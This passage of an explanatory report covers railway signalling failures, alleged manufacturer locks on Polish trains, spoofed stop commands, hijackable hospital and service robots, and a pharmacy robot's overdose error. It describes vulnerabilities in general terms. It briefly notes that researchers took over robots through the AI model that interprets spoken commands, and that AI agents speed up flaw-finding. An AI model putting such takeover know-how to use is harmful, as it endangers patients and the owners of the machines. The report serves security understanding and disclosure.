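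The team then drew a Marey chart, which has stations along one axis and time along the other, so a moving train appears as a sloping line. They could draw a straight line through some of the incidents, according to GovTech's *Rogue Train along the Circle Line MRT* (2016). When they added the direction of travel, they saw that soon after one train braked, the train behind it braked too, and then the one behind that.

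A faulty train coming the other way would produce this sequence. Suppose that trains in each direction run three minutes apart and average 36 km/h (invented figures). The faulty train would meet an oncoming one every 90 seconds, 900 metres further along each time. Each incident would happen near the faulty train, so the incidents would move along the track with it. On the Circle Line, the faults did move along the track at the speed of a train, according to GovTech's *The Passion of Data-driven Policy*.

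The team used video recordings from the stations to identify a train called PV46, which had entered service in 2015. Its location matched more than 95% of the incidents between August and November, Do reported, and the rest were probably ordinary losses of signal. With dozens of trains on the line, PV46 would have been close to only a small fraction of the incidents by chance. Tests the next day confirmed that PV46 was the cause. Along with its normal signals, it was sending out erroneous ones that kept nearby trains from communicating with the track.

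PV46 may have had no signalling trouble of its own, so it could have been missing from the list of affected trains. The engineers had been examining the trains that braked, which were working as designed. Any fleet operator that monitors each machine only for its own faults could miss the source of a problem in the same way.

*Mystery of Circle Line's signalling woes solved* (Tan, 2016) ruled out sabotage. *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2017) gave the official cause as a hardware malfunction on one train, PV46. SMRT had put the train back into service under close supervision with a new component. The LTA and the manufacturer, Alstom, were still checking whether the whole batch of components had the same problem. If it did, Alstom would have to replace them all. The LTA was also considering shielded antennas and a backup antenna for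 the Circle Line and another line with older signalling.

The Circle Line trains shared a radio link, and one broken transmitter disturbed it for every train that came near. The trains did not fail because of a shared computer, unlike the robotaxis in Wuhan, which probably depended on the same servers.

### Joo Koon, where a train moved when it should have stayed put

The Circle Line trains stopped unnecessarily, but on 15 November 2017 an East-West Line train at Joo Koon station started moving while another train stood in front of it.

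Singapore was replacing the line's signalling while trains kept running. The French supplier Thales had installed its CBTC system on a new extension at the western end, but the rest of the line still used an older block system. Trains carried equipment for both systems and switched between them at Pioneer, the station before Joo Koon.

The most detailed sequence of events is in Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision*, an enthusiasts' page based on the official press conferences:

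1. Early that morning, as the first train was leaving its depot, the control computers at its two ends probably lost contact with each other. The new system then registered the six-car train as only three cars long.
2. A backup software function protected the train instead. Near Clementi station, the train passed a track circuit that nobody had yet adapted to the new system, and this cancelled the backup. The older system was in charge there, so the driver had no display that would have shown the problem.
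3. At Pioneer the new system took over and limited the train to 18 km/h. The driver reported this, and the plan was to let the passengers off at Joo Koon and return to the depot.
4. The train reached Joo Koon at 8:18 a.m. Staff had to operate the platform doors by hand, and while the doors were open, the system treated the whole platform as occupied. A second train, with 517 passengers, stopped 36 metres behind.
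5. At 8:20 the first driver closed the doors, which removed the last protection. The second train moved off automatically and hit the first, now empty, at about 16 km/h.

Accounts differ on what the second train's system detected. Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision* reports the LTA's preliminary finding that the system had misidentified the first train as a three-car train and misjudged the distance. Torque's summary of the final findings describes the first train as undetectable. Either error would have led the system to calculate that the second train had room to move.

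If the second train sped up evenly, it took about 16 seconds to cover the 36 metres. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) confirmed that its driver did not manage to apply the emergency brakes in time. Neither the drivers nor the control centre knew that a train could lose its bubble. According to Land Transport Guru, their training had taught them that at least one protection would always remain. Sixteen seconds is long enough to press a button, but a driver who had learned to trust the signalling may have needed longer to conclude that it was wrong.

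The collision injured 37 people, including four SMRT staff, according to Khaw (2018), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*. All had left hospital within a week, though ten needed further outpatient treatment. Torque reported that 36 commuters and two staff were injured. The minister's figure is later and official, so it is probably more accurate.

The official cause was a "software logic issue" in the new system, which could not handle a particular combination of failures. The combination arose from running two signalling systems on one line, and the failures had to occur in a specific order that Thales had not anticipated. The company took full responsibility.

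Trains between Boon Lay and Tuas Link stopped running at 1:58 p.m. and resumed at 5:15 p.m. The collision also disrupted the North-South Line, because that line used the same new system. SMRT ran fewer trains there that evening to leave larger gaps between them, and delays reached 40 minutes. From 20 November the LTA kept the two systems apart by closing the stretch between Joo Koon and the next station, Gul Circle. Passengers took a bus between the two stations until the line reopened fully on 27 May 2018.

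Thales corrected the software and agreed to build a simulation laboratory in Singapore to test new signalling before trains depended on it. Khaw later argued that a similar collision would not recur, since both lines now used only the new system. His argument is convincing for those two lines, but a railway that changes its signalling without closing may have to run the old and new systems together for months. The first train's faults had been harmless while the old system protected it, and became dangerous only when the new one took over.

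### Polish trains that would not start

In 2022, Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, sent four of its Impuls trains to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), instead of to their maker, Newag. SPS finished the maintenance but could not start the trains. According to Rolling Stock World's *Newaggate*, Impuls trains also failed to start after travelling a million kilometres, and several stopped working after 21 November 2022 for no apparent reason.

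SPS tried to use a working train to tow one that had broken down, RAILTARGET reported, but the working train stopped too. With more than half of the trains out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. SPS faced contractual penalties that eventually reached 2 million złoty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). The railway sent the trains back to Newag, which got them working for an additional fee.

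SPS then hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to examine the software. They concluded that Newag had written it to lock the trains under certain conditions. One alleged lock counted the days a train had stood still. Another used satellite positioning to detect independent workshops, according to Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026). Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* describes a third, which reacted to replacement parts without an approved serial number.

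Newag denies all this, calling its software "clean" and the accusations a smear by a competitor (Newag, 2023). The company pointed out that servicing trains it had already delivered brought in only about 5% of its revenue, whereas servicing was SPS's main business. That is relevant to motive, but the share could be small because railways were free to have their trains serviced elsewhere, and it doesn't show what the software contained. RAILTARGET reported that Newag had attributed the stoppages to a "safety system", but that the trains' 20,000 pages of documentation did not mention one.

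Newag sued SPS and members of Dragon Sector in Warsaw for more than 6.4 million złoty over copyright and unfair competition, and in Gdańsk for more than 5.1 million złoty, partly over damage to its reputation. SPS was preparing a counterclaim seeking an apology and compensation for losses from the trains' downtime, according to Krechetov and Savenkova in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*.

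Newag argues in its *Biała księga chronologia* (2025) that only an authorised holder of software may decompile it (turn machine code back into something people can read). It says the researchers, SPS and the railway all lacked that right because the railway had never bought a licence for the control software. This argument is about how the researchers obtained their evidence, so the locks could have existed even if a court accepts it.

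When the Warsaw case opened on 28 August 2024, Newag admitted that the Dragon Sector researchers had not modified the trains' software, according to Woźniak's *Newag admits*. Radio Kraków's *Newag kontra hakerzy* likewise reported that the company had dropped its claim of unauthorised changes but still accused the researchers of unlawful interference. The admission makes it much harder to argue that Dragon Sector planted the locks, but it doesn't settle who wrote them or why.

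Prosecutors in Kraków are investigating whether somebody misled the users of several dozen Newag trains and caused them financial loss, according to a reply to parliament by Bilewicz, a deputy prosecutor general. Myrcha (2025), writing for the justice ministry, reported that the evidence so far did not support a charge of endangering many people under Article 165 of the criminal code. The alleged offence is closer to fraud than to an attack on passengers. The competition authority had sent more than 50 requests for information and was considering a possible abuse of a dominant position, according to another reply published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament.

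Poland's acceptance checks would probably not have revealed such a lock. According to another reply published by the Sejm, inspectors test whether a train's systems work as specified but do not examine the source code. A train that locks only after ten days in a competitor's workshop, for instance, would pass every functional test on delivery.

If the researchers are right, someone who worked for the manufacturer intended the stoppages and didn't need to break in to cause them, so they were neither a fault nor a hijack. The effect on the railway was still much the same as an intrusion, because another party could disable the railway's own trains without its consent.

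### A stop command that anyone could send

On the evening of 25 August 2023, false radio commands stopped about 20 trains near Szczecin in north-western Poland. Similar stoppages followed elsewhere that weekend. The railway restored traffic within hours and reported no danger to passengers. Police detained two men in the north-eastern city of Białystok.

The senders had imitated the emergency radio signal that railway staff use to stop every train within range, for example when they see an obstacle on the track. They had not broken into any computer. The receivers on the trains check that a transmission has the right form but do not authenticate the sender, so anyone who can reproduce the signal can stop trains without a password or any knowledge of the trains' software.

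Leaving out a check on the sender is an understandable design choice. An emergency command has to work immediately for any driver or dispatcher, and a receiver that rejects a genuine one may cause a collision. A false stop seemed to cause only a delay, so a check would have appeared to add a risk and prevent very little.

Someone who wants to cause disruption can send false stops on purpose, as often as they like and at the worst moment, but the reasoning treats them as rare accidents. The more reliably a fleet responds to a stop command, the more useful that command is to an attacker, who can use the fail-safe to halt the whole fleet with one simple instruction. Vivek and colleagues had identified the same danger in cars that disable themselves when they detect an intruder.

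Authenticating stop commands need not make trains much less safe. If staff sent 100 genuine commands a year and the check wrongly rejected one in 10,000 (invented figures), a genuine command would fail about once a century. The bigger worry is that many checks might fail together. Every locomotive, including those visiting from other countries, needs valid digital keys, and if a batch of keys expired overnight, all the trains that carried them would reject genuine stop commands.

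Authentication also protects only against forged commands. Interference from PV46 blocked the other Circle Line trains' normal signals, and they braked because they had lost contact, although PV46 never sent them a stop command. Deliberate interference could have the same effect on a railway that authenticates every message. Measures such as the backup antenna that the LTA considered are meant to deal with interference.

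American freight trains have a related weakness. A device at the back of the train exchanges data by radio with one in the locomotive and can receive commands to apply the brakes. In July 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that the two devices do not adequately verify these commands. An attacker could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail, according to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* (2025).

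Brake failure is the more serious possibility because the train may be unable to stop when it has to. In the advisory, CISA said that it knew of no attack that had used the vulnerability and that an attacker could not use it over the internet. An attacker would have to be within radio range of a train, so stopping many trains across the country would take many people or a lot of travel.

The weakness is in a communication standard, so it affects every version and devices from several manufacturers. Waymo could correct thousands of cars with a software update, but Siemens, one of the manufacturers, has no software fix planned, and the remedy is to replace the equipment. The Association of American Railroads, which maintains the standard, is developing new equipment and a new protocol, but CISA's advisory gives no completion date. SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio* reported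 that the industry had known of the problem for 20 years. Railway equipment lasts for decades, and devices from different makers and owners must work together, so one railway can't easily move to a new protocol alone.

### Getting stopped trains moving again

Stopping the trains seems to have injured nobody on the Circle Line in 2016 or in Poland in 2022 and 2023, whereas the injuries at Joo Koon happened because a train moved. This supports the railway engineers' preference for stopping trains, but the harm also depends on how long a stop lasts. Passengers in a crowded, poorly ventilated train may fall ill, or force the doors and walk along the track. A stopped freight train also blocks the line for the trains behind it.

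Staff usually have to bypass the automatic system to restart a train without its normal signalling. On the East-West Line, this means driving manually at no more than 18 km/h. At the braking rate used earlier, the train needs about 12.5 metres to stop, which is within the driver's sight. But travelling ten kilometres at that speed takes more than half an hour, and on a driverless line, someone must first reach the train.

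Handling a disabled train can also create new hazards. At Joo Koon, the driver closed the platform doors to take a faulty train out of service and could not have known that the doors were its last protection. In February 2025, an engineering vehicle broke down in Singapore's Bishan Depot and kept trains from leaving for the morning service. SMRT tried to move it with a rescue train but had a further problem with its wheels, according to LTA (2025). After more disruptions that summer, a government taskforce reviewed how operators restore service, look after passengers and maintain trains, according to LTA's *Rail Reliability Taskforce Submits Its Recommendations* (2025).

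False stop commands make such work more dangerous because they pressure staff to restart quickly. Controllers who have cleared 19 false alarms in one weekend may clear the twentieth alarm just as fast, even if something is on the track.

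## Hospital delivery robots and other service robots open to takeover

In December 2021, security researchers found vulnerabilities in some hospitals' delivery robots that would let an intruder steer them and look through their cameras, among other things. By comparison, whoever sent the false radio commands in Poland could only make trains stop. The researchers did not find evidence of an attack on the robots.

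The robots were TUGs, self-driving carts made by Aethon, which is owned by the Singaporean group ST Engineering. A TUG carries meals and linen through a hospital, along with medicines and laboratory samples in its drawers. It finds its way with cameras and sensors, calls lifts and opens automatic doors. A computer in the hospital, the TUG Home Base Server, sends it orders. Aethon's robots worked in more than 150 hospitals, usually in fleets of dozens, according to IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots*.

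### Five flaws in one server

The most reliable account of the flaws is a US government advisory from April 2022, CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*. It lists five, with scores on a standard severity scale that runs to 10:

- The worst, at 9.8, let an outsider connect to the channel between the server and the robots without logging in, and take control of the robots.
- Two flaws at 8.2 let an outsider create administrator accounts, change or delete other people's accounts, and obtain passwords in scrambled form.
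- Two flaws at 7.6 let an attacker plant code in the fleet's management pages, which would then run in a staff member's browser.

The scale measures how easily an attacker could use a flaw and what the attack would do to the computer system, but not the harm to patients.

All five flaws were in the server, but they exposed every robot that took orders from it. The robots trusted the server completely, according to Industrial Cyber's *Cynerio detects JekyllBot:5 vulnerabilities in Aethon TUG smart autonomous robots*. The portal's security checks ran in the visitor's browser, where the visitor could bypass them. A TUG in perfect working order would therefore have followed an intruder's commands, and a single server could command from a dozen to more than 100 robots.

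Asher Brass and Daniel Brodie, who made the discovery, worked for Cynerio, an Israeli company that sells security for hospital devices. Brass was working at a customer's hospital when odd network traffic from lift and door sensors led him to the server. He then found a search engine result that led to TUG consoles at other hospitals, and through it he could see photos from inside one of those hospitals.

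Cynerio had a commercial reason to make the flaws sound alarming, and its list of possible attacks included robots crashing into visitors. In a more restrained advisory, CISA warns that an attacker could disable the system, expose sensitive information or gain "full control of robot functions". The advisory supports Cynerio's main claim but doesn't establish how much damage a slow cart could do in a real hospital.

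### A delayed drug, a blocked lift and a camera view

Cynerio's researchers demonstrated the early steps an intruder could take to disrupt one ward, but the steps that would affect patients are inferences.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The intruder gets into the server | Demonstrated at a customer's hospital, and at another over the internet |
| They see maps, camera pictures and what each robot is doing | Demonstrated |
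| They send a robot an order | CISA confirmed that the flaw allowed this, but accounts differ on what the researchers tried |
| The robot abandons a delivery or occupies a lift | Inferred from the orders that Brass said it would accept |
| A drug arrives late, or a patient waits for the lift | Inferred, with no known case |

The accounts conflict on the third step, exploiting the flaws. Brass told IT Brew that he never attempted it. Industrial Cyber reported that Cynerio did exploit them, and quoted the company as saying the system checked none of the actions its researchers tested. Perhaps the researchers sent harmless test requests but did not drive a robot around a working hospital.

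One late delivery would often be only a nuisance, because the ward might have the drug in its dispensing cabinet, or the pharmacy could send it by pneumatic tube or with a porter. Covering for the whole fleet is harder. In a hypothetical hospital where 30 robots each make two deliveries an hour and a porter needs 15 minutes for each trip, losing the robots would mean finding 15 extra porters. The hospital might manage that on a weekday afternoon, but probably not at 3 a.m.

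A blocked lift could do more harm than a late drug delivery because it affects people who have nothing to do with the robots, such as a patient on the way to surgery, much as Waymos in Austin held up ambulances. An intruder who can see through the robots' cameras could make this worse, because they would know when a corridor is busy. But staff can see a cart blocking a lift and can presumably push it out unless it is very heavy or jammed. A few blocked lifts are also much less dangerous in a hospital that has a dozen.

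### How Aethon closed the holes

Brass reported the flaws through CISA, and Aethon released patches a week later, according to IT Brew. The company also changed the firewalls at hospitals with vulnerable robots, which kept outsiders out while it made permanent repairs. Robots at some hospitals needed new firmware and an updated operating system. At every site, Aethon checked that the firewall was active and installed Version 24 of the server software, which fixed the flaws.

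HHS's *ICS Advisory* (2022), an alert from the US health department, passed on CISA's advice that hospitals should keep such servers off the internet and separate from the office network. TUGs do not need an open internet connection, but some hospitals had given them one, according to CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs*. Even a well-separated TUG network has to connect to the lifts and doors, so an intruder who got into those systems might still reach the robots.

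Aethon's chief executive, Peter Seiff, said that nobody had exploited the flaws at any site. Cynerio agreed, which makes the claim somewhat more credible because a security company would have had good reason to publicise an attack. There are no reports of harm to patients.

Seiff also said that the system did not interact with sensitive data. That claim is less convincing, since Brass had seen pictures from inside a hospital. A photograph of a patient in a corridor is sensitive too, though Seiff may have meant only medical records.

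### Pudu: a valid login for everyone's robots

The TUG flaws affected one hospital's fleet at a time because each hospital had its own server. In August 2025, a researcher found a similar weakness in the central servers of Pudu Robotics, a Chinese maker of service robots. Its best-known product is BellaBot, a cat-faced robot waiter, but it also makes robots that clean, disinfect and deliver. BobDaHacker (2025) wrote in *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* that a hospital in Bangkok used Pudu robots to deliver medicine.

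Pudu's servers checked whether a person had a valid login but not whether the robot belonged to that person. According to BobDaHacker's post, a stranger could list the robots at any site, change their settings and send them anywhere. The post illustrates this with requests to the servers. Its hospital scenarios, such as a diverted medicine delivery or a cleaning robot in an operating theatre, are speculation.

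BobDaHacker first wrote to Pudu on 12 August and emailed more than 50 of its staff on 21 August, but got no reply. The researcher then warned some of Pudu's largest customers, including a Japanese group with over 7,000 restaurants. Pudu replied within 48 hours and fixed the vulnerability two days later.

BobDaHacker's original post accused Pudu of ignoring the danger until its sales were at risk, but BobDaHacker withdrew the accusation on 3 September after meeting with the company. Pudu said it had not received the first emails and had started work as soon as it saw the report through another channel. It also set up an address for security reports. The correction is generous to Pudu, given that more than 50 emails to staff had gone unanswered, but a company without a security contact could plausibly lose such a message. Nobody outside Pudu seems to have published a check of the fix.

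Other makers have made the same mistake. One valid login could reach every Yarbo robot worldwide, according to *CVE-2026-7368* (2026), a record from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Shark's robot vacuums had a similar fault until July 2026. Anyone with the digital certificate from one vacuum could command others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The person who found the fault tested it only on two vacuums he had bought himself.

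### Unitree: a flaw that could pass from robot to robot

Unitree, another Chinese company, makes four-legged and humanoid robots used in laboratories and universities. On 20 September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four of its models, the Go2, B2, G1 and H1. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), anyone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of one of these robots. The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi, and the same secret keys worked on every robot. The four models share firmware, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025).

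Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "wormable", meaning an infected robot could look for others in range and infect them without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautioned that any real spread would depend on how owners had set up, updated and used their robots.

The two had contacted Unitree in May. In July, the company indicated that a fix might take years, according to *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice from AHA!, a hacker group that publishes vulnerabilities. Unitree then stopped replying. Nine days after the disclosure, it announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out. AHA! found on 7 October that recent updates had not fixed the flaw. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), the group published a weakness in how Unitree protects its update files in January 2026 without warning the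 company, because relations had become so poor.

Unitree also replied that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only with the user's permission, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). This protects well against intruders on the internet, but not against someone nearby with a Bluetooth device.

On 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme published another way to take over the G1. He reproduced it on four robots, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). He also showed that one G1 could attack another. This is the best evidence so far that robots can infect each other, but he tested the attack on only two robots in one room, so the test doesn't show how far an infection would travel through a building.

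This time the attack needed a key specific to each robot. Laflamme's method worked on firmware released after the versions in the 2025 tests, so Unitree had probably replaced the shared keys in the G1 by then. But Unitree's cloud service would give a robot's key to anyone with a Unitree account, even if someone else owned the robot.

Unitree handled this report much better. It corrected the cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and paid him a reward. According to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026), he called the collaboration close to ideal. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that a corrected version of the robots' own software existed. By December, Modern Robotics had reported that firmware from 1 September was said to block the attack, but that Laflamme had not checked it. These sources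 do not establish whether owners of the Go2, B2 and H1 have a complete repair for the 2025 flaw.

### Takeover through a server and spread between machines

An intruder who takes over a server can command every robot connected to it, anywhere, but an infection that spreads by Bluetooth can reach only nearby robots. If a hypothetical maker had 10,000 robots, with 20 at each of 500 sites, a break-in at its server would expose all 10,000 at once. One robot infected over Bluetooth would expose only the other 19 at its site, unless an infected robot was taken to another site or walked there.

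An infection could still spread quickly within a site. If each infected robot needs five minutes to infect one more, the number doubles every five minutes, and all 20 are infected after 25 minutes. Staff would have little time to notice, particularly if the robots kept working normally.

If each infected robot would infect three others before staff switched it off, the branching ratio is three and the infection tends to grow. The ratio falls below one once more than two-thirds of the robots are patched. A maker can therefore stop an epidemic without updating every robot, though an attacker in range can still take over the unpatched ones.

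If the flaw is in the server, updating some of the robots may not help, because they are following the server's commands as designed. But as with the Fiat Chrysler cars in 2015, one central change can protect the whole fleet, whereas new firmware has to reach each robot. Pudu took days to make its change.

Disconnecting robots from the internet stops an intruder who works through the maker's servers, but it does not stop an infection that spreads by Bluetooth. It may also keep the robots from receiving the update that would protect them. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advised Unitree owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and switch off Bluetooth.

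The worst TUG flaw received a severity score of 9.8, while the 2025 Unitree flaw scored 7.3 despite giving complete control, partly because the attacker has to be nearby. The 7.3 is probably too low, since it was also based on the attacker needing some kind of login. AHA! called that requirement somewhat misleading because the login was so easy to bypass.

In December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in *Skynet Starter Kit* that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service had let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. They also got in over Bluetooth and through the AI model that interprets spoken instructions to the robot.

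The attack Laflamme published combined the two routes, because it spread by radio but needed keys from the cloud. After the July repair, an attacker needed an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier, according to Хакер. An infection could therefore probably no longer spread to another owner's robot. It might still spread through a fleet whose robots are all linked to one account, which is convenient for a hospital or warehouse. Using separate accounts for separate groups of robots would be an easy way to limit the spread.

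### What AI changes about finding flaws

Taking over a robot used to require expertise in its software, radio links and servers. AI systems can now do much of that work. In early 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller and used an AI coding assistant to work out how it communicated with DJI's servers. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026). He could have watched through their cameras, but reported the flaw instead. DJI fixed the main flaw, but other problems remained in mid-February, according to Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026).

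Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured most directly how quickly AI can help find flaws in service robots. They gave an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps, the product names of a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. With people guiding it, the agent helped find 38 flaws in about seven hours. The team estimated that human experts would have needed 33 hours. The lawnmower's flaws made it possible to reach 267 machines through login details that the whole fleet shared.

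The size of the speed-up is uncertain because the times were approximate and did not come from a controlled comparison. A separate human team also got similar results on the exoskeleton in about five hours. Two of the 38 flaws came from reading code, without a working test, and another appeared only once. The paper claims that such findings would previously have taken "months of specialized security research", which is hard to reconcile with its own estimate of 33 hours. Most of the team works for Alias Robotics, which sells security for robots, and Laflamme is one of its outside collaborators.

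In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Arizona State University to look for flaws in Windows drivers, operating systems, firmware and web applications. The same workflow was effective on all of them. They don't name robots among their targets, but service robots also depend on firmware and web services.

AI lets more people look for flaws in robots, and lets them check more products for the same money. Someone may now spend an afternoon examining a hospital robot that no specialist would have spent a week on. The robots were already vulnerable, though. Cynerio described the TUG flaws as needing very little skill to exploit, and did not mention using AI to find them.

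Repairs have not sped up as much. If an AI agent cuts the search for security flaws from 33 hours to 7 but the maker still needs two months for the repair, the fix arrives only about a day sooner. Attackers don't have to wait for the repair, so they benefit fully from the faster search. Makers can narrow the gap by running the same tools before they sell a robot, when they have the source code and no fleet to update.

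AI may also help defend robots in service. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) tested an AI attacker against a Unitree G1 and a robot lawnmower. With Alias Robotics' defensive software installed, the attacker's success rate fell from 79% to 14% on the G1 and from 75% to 8% on the mower, and it never gained control of a safety-critical function. However, Alias Robotics, which sells the defence, supplied the attacking agent too. Attackers can also try more than once. At 14% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have a 78% chance of at least one success, although a defence that blocks the intruder after the first attempt would lower that.

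Many known flaws in robots have no confirmed fix. In December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of robot flaws. Modern Robotics reported that the database had evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 robot flaws, or about half, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. Some makers may have fixed their robots without announcing it. Others do not want reports of flaws. When Mayoral-Vilches and his team tried to report the flaws in the exoskeleton, its maker, Hypershell, replied that it was "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports".

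## A pharmacy robot that filled a wrong order exactly, and what bar-code checks catch

A hospital robot can harm a patient without being hijacked or malfunctioning. In 2013, a pharmacy robot at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) packed 38½ antibiotic tablets for a 16-year-old boy who should have had one, because the order was wrong. The bar-code scan at his bedside confirmed that the packages matched the order.

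Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, interviewed people involved in the case and described what happened in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). Most other accounts rely on the book.

### From the order to the bedside

A hospital drug order starts when a doctor types the drug, dose and times into the patient's electronic record. A pharmacist reviews the order, and a person or a machine fills it. UCSF's robot, which cost $7 million and arrived in 2010, takes pills from shelves, seals them in shrink-wrapped packages with bar codes, and binds the packages with plastic rings. Technicians sort the packages by location, and a van carries them to locked cabinets on the wards, according to passages from Wachter on Rough Type, technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog.

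Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the bar codes on the package and on the patient's wristband, and a computer compares them with the patient's medication list. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) describes the aim as confirming five "rights": the right patient, drug, dose, route and time.

When people fill orders, a pharmacist normally checks the result. Grissinger (2010), in *Warning! Don't Miss Important Computer Alerts*, describes this check as comparing the order, the label and the finished product. Of 21 hospitals surveyed in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, 16 had technicians fill orders and pharmacists check them, according to *Statistical process control within the Six Sigma DMAIC framework*. UCSF had dropped this check for orders that went to the robot. A hospital pharmacist named Chan told Wachter the reasoning was that "you're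 paying so much money because it's so accurate".

That makes sense if the check is only meant to catch picking mistakes, which a robot rarely makes. But a pharmacist who looks at a tray of pills also gets another chance to notice a strange order, and the hospital gave that up too.

### One tablet becomes 38½

The boy had a rare genetic disease called NEMO deficiency syndrome and had come to the hospital for a colonoscopy. He regularly took Septra, a common antibiotic. A pharmacist asked the resident physician who had ordered it to change the dose to 160 mg, the amount in one tablet. The resident typed 160, but the unit on the order was milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

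Accounts differ slightly on why the order was in milligrams per kilogram. Salber (2015), in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT*, writes that the system defaulted to the unit last used, the one in the original order. EyeWorld (2017), an eye surgeons' magazine, describes milligrams per kilogram as the default for children under 40 kg. Both could be right if the under-40 kg default set the unit in the original order and the second order inherited it.

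The boy weighed about 38.6 kg, so the order came to 160 × 38.6 = 6,176 mg. At 160 mg per tablet, that is 38.6 tablets, or 38½ to the nearest half. The 160s cancel out, so the number of tablets equals the patient's weight in kilograms. The same error would have given a 10 kg toddler ten times the intended dose. Because the boy was just under the 40 kg limit, his overdose was nearly the largest the error could produce.

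Five checks stood between the order and the boy.

| Check | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriber's alert | The dose with a limit | A warning, which the doctor dismissed |
| Pharmacist's review | The order with what the patient needed | No objection |
| Robot | The packages with the order | A match |
| Bedside scanner | The bar code with the order | A match |
| Nurse's judgement | The number of pills with her experience | Doubt, until she scanned the first pill |

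The resident had dozens of unfinished tasks and more sick children to see. She assumed the warning was another irrelevant one and dismissed it, and the order went back to the pharmacy with a doctor's signature. The pharmacy had asked for 160, so whoever reviewed the new order may have seen that number and overlooked the unit, though this is a guess. The robot then put the tablets on about half a dozen rings.

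The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked at the hospital for ten months and was filling in on an unfamiliar ward. She had given this antibiotic only as a liquid or through a drip, so she had little idea how many tablets were normal. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), the dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first pill instead, and the computer confirmed a dose of 39, presumably because the half tablet had its own package. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he did not object either.

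He swallowed them all. According to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he later felt anxious, mildly confused and "numb all over", and the staff discovered the error only then. He had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but recovered.

### Whether a human packer would have noticed

Carr argues on Rough Type that a pharmacist or technician would "almost certainly" have noticed something wrong with the order while filling it. Wachter himself, as EyeWorld summarises him, says that a person might have. Wachter's version is easier to defend. Counting out 38 tablets and cutting another in half takes time and is plainly odd in a way that a line on a screen is not, but Levitt had all the tablets in front of her and went ahead. The technicians who sorted the robot's output probably handled the rings too, although a stack of sealed packages is less striking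 than a heap of loose pills.

The system was less safe than its five checks made it look, because two of them, the robot and the scanner, check against the order and so can't stop a wrong order. If the other three each independently stopped nine out of ten wrong orders (an invented figure), one in 1,000 would reach a patient. Five such checks would let through only one in 100,000.

Those three may be weaker than they look. Clinicians override up to 96% of computer alerts, according to AHRQ PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. If they dismissed important alerts as often as the rest, about one wrong order in 100 would get through. If a matching scan also reassured nurses so much that they stopped only half of the wrong orders they saw, about one in 20 would get through. The scanner would then make this kind of error more likely to reach the patient,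 even while preventing others.

Wachter thinks this reassurance is dangerous. He told GBH that people defer to computers because they are used to the computer being right more often than they are. Bokser (2013) calls the same risk in computerised ordering "automation complacency" in *A Weighty Mistake*, a teaching case about a toddler's dose.

Checks by people can also be poor. In *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, Vázquez‐Cornejo, Morales‐Ríos and colleagues studied children starting leukaemia treatment at a Mexican hospital. Staff intercepted only 3.7% of prescription errors, and 94.8% of the wrong doses continued through the medication process. The study counted 12.2 harmful events from overdoses for every 100 children. Restoring the pharmacist's check of the tray would therefore have given UCSF another chance to catch the error, but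 perhaps not a very good one.

### Warnings about the dose itself

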